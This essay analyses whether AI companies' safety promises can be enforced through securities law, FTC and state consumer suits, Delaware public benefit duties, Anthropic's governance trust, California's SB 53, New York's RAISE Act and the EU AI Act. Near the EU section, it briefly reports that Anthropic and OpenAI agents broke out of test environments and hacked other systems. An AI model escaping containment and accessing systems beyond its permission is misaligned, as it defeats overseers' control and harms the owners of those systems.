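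In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a union pension fund's claim that Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics had misled investors about how the company's leaders behaved. Mark Hurd, the chief executive, had promoted the code after an earlier spying scandal at HP. He resigned in 2010, after HP said that inaccurate expense reports had concealed his relationship with a contractor, and the share price fell. The judges called the code "inherently aspirational" because HP had described how it wanted people to act without claiming that everyone did. They also feared that the fund's theory would turn every breach of a published code into securities fraud.

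Two years later, in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the Second Circuit, another appeals court, applied similar reasoning to statements that sounded more factual. The health insurer Cigna had told investors that it had established policies and procedures to comply with Medicare's rules. In 2016 regulators barred it from enrolling new customers in some Medicare plans for serious violations. The court found the statements too generic to mislead a reasonable investor, partly because Cigna had surrounded them with warnings about how complicated the rules were. A court would probably treat an AI lab's claim to investors that it has "robust safety processes" the same way.

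The Supreme Court left slightly more room for investors in a case against Goldman Sachs. The bank had published statements such as "our clients' interests always come first", according to the law firm Troutman Pepper's *US Supreme Court Reverses Class Certification in 10b-5 Action*. In 2010 the government accused Goldman of selling clients a mortgage investment without telling them that a hedge fund betting against the investment had helped choose the mortgages. Goldman's shares fell, and stockholders sued.

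The stockholders claimed only that the statements had kept the share price from falling, not that they had raised it. Suppose a share trades at $100 but would trade at $90 if investors knew how the bank handled conflicts of interest. On this theory, a reassuring statement causes harm by keeping the price at $100. It is hard to prove that anyone would have paid less without such a bland sentence. The court held in 2021 that a statement's generic nature is often important evidence on that question, according to SCOTUSblog's *Goldman Sachs Group Inc. v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System*, but it also required defendants to prove that a statement had no effect on the price.

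Goldman eventually met that burden. The Second Circuit set aside the stockholders' class certification in August 2021 (Justia, *Arkansas Teacher Retirement System v. Goldman Sachs Group, Inc*, 2021). After the lower court reconsidered the case, the Second Circuit ended the class action in 2023, about thirteen years after the dispute began.

These cases protect almost any mission statement, but not a specific falsehood. If a lab tells investors that outside testers examined every model before release, when they examined only half, a court can check the claim against the lab's records. The law is stricter for a prospectus, because buyers in the offering can sue over a material misstatement without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

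Securities law protects only investors' money. If a lab broke a safety promise and harmed the public but made its stockholders richer, those stockholders would have no loss to sue over.

### Claims made to customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. The FTC also disregards puffery, and customers themselves cannot sue under the FTC Act.

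The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order and seek large penalties if the company breaches it. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises and accepted an order forbidding further misrepresentations. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. Facebook had made its privacy promises voluntarily, so the case is a good precedent for holding a company legally to its own words. However, the FTC acted on specific claims about what users could keep private, not on Facebook's mission of connecting people.

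On 14 October 2026 the FTC demanded documents about recent safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to a source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The marketing materials may prove the most important, because investigators can compare what each company told customers with what its staff knew. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company filed its prospectus. Such demands gather evidence, and an investigation can end without a case.

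Eight state attorneys general went further than the FTC and sued OpenAI on the same day that the agency sent its first demands, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* in Tech Policy Press. The states say the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

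The word "safe" could be easier to enforce in a consumer protection case than in one brought by investors. A parent choosing an app for a child has good reason to take the word literally, and a court can compare it with the product's record. In a mission such as "safe AI for everyone", "safe" describes a goal, and a court would be more likely to call it puffery. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack also concerns what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards.

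### Executives' warnings as evidence

Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The groups treat the companies' statements as admissions of danger rather than accusing the companies of breaking promises.

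Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), named after the first plaintiff, quotes the companies' leaders at length. It cites Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's amended prospectus, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

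These quotations are good evidence that the companies knew about the risks, but they do not make the work illegal. The groups rely on a California law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups list five practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. No statute plainly forbids either, so the groups will have to persuade a judge that existing law does.

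They also have to show standing to sue, which under this law means a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. California's highest court has accepted staff time that an organization spent responding to the practice as such a loss. The state's attorney general doesn't have to meet this requirement. No court had ruled on the groups' claims when Bot Mutiny reported on the case, the day after they filed it.

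### Who can enforce a public benefit charter?

Corporate law comes closest to enforcing a mission directly. Anthropic and OpenAI Group are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors have a legal duty to balance profit against the mission.

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce that balance. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Stockholders in a private company worth $1 trillion would need $20 billion in shares to sue, but after a listing, two hundred people with $10,000 in shares each could sue together.

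The people a mission is supposed to benefit cannot sue to enforce it. Delaware law specifies that directors owe them no duty based on their interest in the public benefit. Someone injured by an AI system may be able to sue over the injury, but not over the company's neglect of "the long-term benefit of humanity".

Stockholders who do sue will find it hard to win. Directors meet the duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. If the directors of a lab read a report on a dangerous flaw, discussed it for a day and released the model anyway because hospitals were waiting for it, a court would almost certainly let the decision stand. The stockholders would have a much better case if the directors had approved the release without asking for the test results, because the decision would not have been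 informed.

Stockholders who win a suit might get a court order, but probably no money from the directors. Most corporate charters protect directors from paying damages for honest mistakes. In Delaware, a director without a conflict of interest does not lose that protection merely by failing to balance the interests properly, unless the charter provides otherwise.

Directors must also report to stockholders at least every two years on how well the company has promoted its public benefit. But the board chooses the standards for measuring progress, and the law does not require it to publish the report. A lab could count scientific papers or free student accounts and report excellent progress without mentioning a release that its safety staff opposed.

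The duty may be more useful as a defence for a board when investors complain that it has delayed a profitable model. This could matter a great deal to directors who already want to be careful, but it does little to make other directors more careful.

### Anthropic's trust and its prospectus

Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the public benefit form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". The trust is meant to supply that accountability.

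The trust has less control over the board than the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) suggests. According to Ortutay, the trust directly elects three of the seven directors, and other stockholders elect another three. The founders' holding company has a majority of those stockholders' votes, so the founders can decide all three seats. The trust nominates the seventh director, but can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

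If the three directors elected by the trust wanted to stop a release and three others wanted to go ahead, the seventh would have the deciding vote, and the trust could not replace that director on its own. Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that the trustees cannot make everyday decisions for the board or management. Trustees who disagree with the directors have to remove them, and they may not be able to remove a majority.

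The trustees' backgrounds matter too. In October 2026 they were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with a fifth seat empty (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz therefore sees the trust as a body for good governance, not AI safety. That may be a little harsh, since the trustees can hire technical advisers, but they would need good advice to challenge the founders on whether a model is safe.

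The trust could become more powerful over time. The founders' special share disappears once their holding company has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

Outsiders have no obvious way to make the trustees act. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's designers, describes its original structure. The company could enforce the trust agreement, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough shares for long enough. A supermajority of stockholders could also change the trust's powers. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* concluded from such terms that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. That criticism predates the 2026 share structure, but the founders and employees together can still overrule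 the trust.

Anthropic warns investors that ordinary stockholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes and may find it difficult to replace directors and managers, as Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes. It also discloses the directors' duty to balance profit against the mission.

These disclosures give Anthropic some legal protection against investors who later complain that it gave up profits for safety, because they will have bought their shares after Anthropic disclosed that this could happen. The company has also protected itself against the opposite complaint by promising to balance the interests rather than put safety first. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down in the filing both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, a stockholder who wants to enforce the mission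 will find little in the prospectus to support the case.

Law360 counts more than 90 pages of risk disclosures in Anthropic's IPO filing. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that these pages contain little about the risks to people other than investors. This is fair, but a prospectus exists to protect people buying shares, so a danger to the public belongs in it mainly when it could also cost investors money.

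### Laws that make safety frameworks enforceable

Recent laws hold AI companies to their commitments more directly by requiring the largest developers to write a safety framework and penalizing them for misdescribing or ignoring it.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

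SB 53 thus removes the puffery problem for much of what a lab promises. If a framework requires a particular test before release and the company skips it, the attorney general does not have to show that any customer or investor relied on the promise. But the company still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and it can weaken them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

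A dispute in February 2026 showed that even a detailed safety framework can be ambiguous. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model with advanced hacking abilities, without safeguards against the model acting on its own, which OpenAI's framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had complied with the law. No court appears to have imposed a penalty under SB 53.

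New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties. Companies will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 set those maximums at $10 million and $30 million, and it prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes that brought it closer to California's law. Those changes removed the prohibition, which would have applied regardless of what a company wrote in its framework.

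Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and those that sign its safety chapter must write a safety framework and follow it. Because the code is voluntary, breaking a framework is not automatically an offence, but it could be evidence against a company if the European Commission accused it of failing to reduce a risk.

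Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine them for giving it misleading information. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other systems.

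European penalties can be far larger than American ones. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the company took in $1 million, California's maximum penalty, about every eight minutes. Four such quarters would bring in about $67 billion, and a European fine of 3% of that would be $2 billion. California's penalty would be a negligible sum for Anthropic, but it could still hurt the company through bad publicity and the internal documents that a lawsuit might expose.

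### Does liability make companies promise less?

If courts punish broken promises, companies have a reason to make fewer of them. Suppose a precise safety promise is worth $10 million to a lab in goodwill, and the lab thinks it has a 20% chance of breaking the promise by accident. A $30 million penalty has an expected cost of $6 million, so the lab still makes the promise. If the penalty is $60 million, the expected cost is $12 million, and the lab will prefer a vaguer statement, such as "we take safety seriously".

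The law on puffery strengthens this incentive, because vague principles are legally safer to publish than a testable rule. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 made frameworks enforceable. That seems to fit, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the law caused the change. The company gave other reasons, and a possible $1 million penalty would hardly have worried it.

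The response to the European code is more informative. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed the whole code, even though violations would later carry large fines. The AI Act's duties applied to all of them whether they signed or not, so refusing did little to reduce a company's obligations. The best answer to the objection is probably that liability may discourage optional promises, but a company cannot avoid a legal minimum by saying less.

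A legal minimum does not protect more ambitious promises, though. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a company to stop if its rivals are careless, and a lab that adds such a rule to its framework takes on a legal risk that its competitors do not. Legislators could reduce this risk by excusing honest mistakes, as SB 53 already does for statements made in good faith, or by requiring companies to give notice before weakening their frameworks, so that people could object while the old promise was still in force.

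Liability may also discourage candour about danger. If the advocacy groups win partly because Altman and Amodei spoke openly about catastrophe, company lawyers will tell other executives to say less, and the public would lose some useful warnings. Securities law, however, encourages disclosure, because a company can be sued for hiding a serious risk from its investors. Anthropic therefore has a legal reason to describe catastrophic risks in its prospectus, even though the advocacy groups can quote the description against it.

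Companies that make promises together also risk antitrust suits. In September 2026, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly making an illegal agreement to slow AI development, at the possible expense of paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit may fail, but it targets the kind of coordination that Anthropic says it needs before it can slow down, since a lab that pauses alone may lose customers to rivals. Governments could remove the antitrust risk by ordering the pause themselves or by exempting narrow safety agreements from antitrust law.
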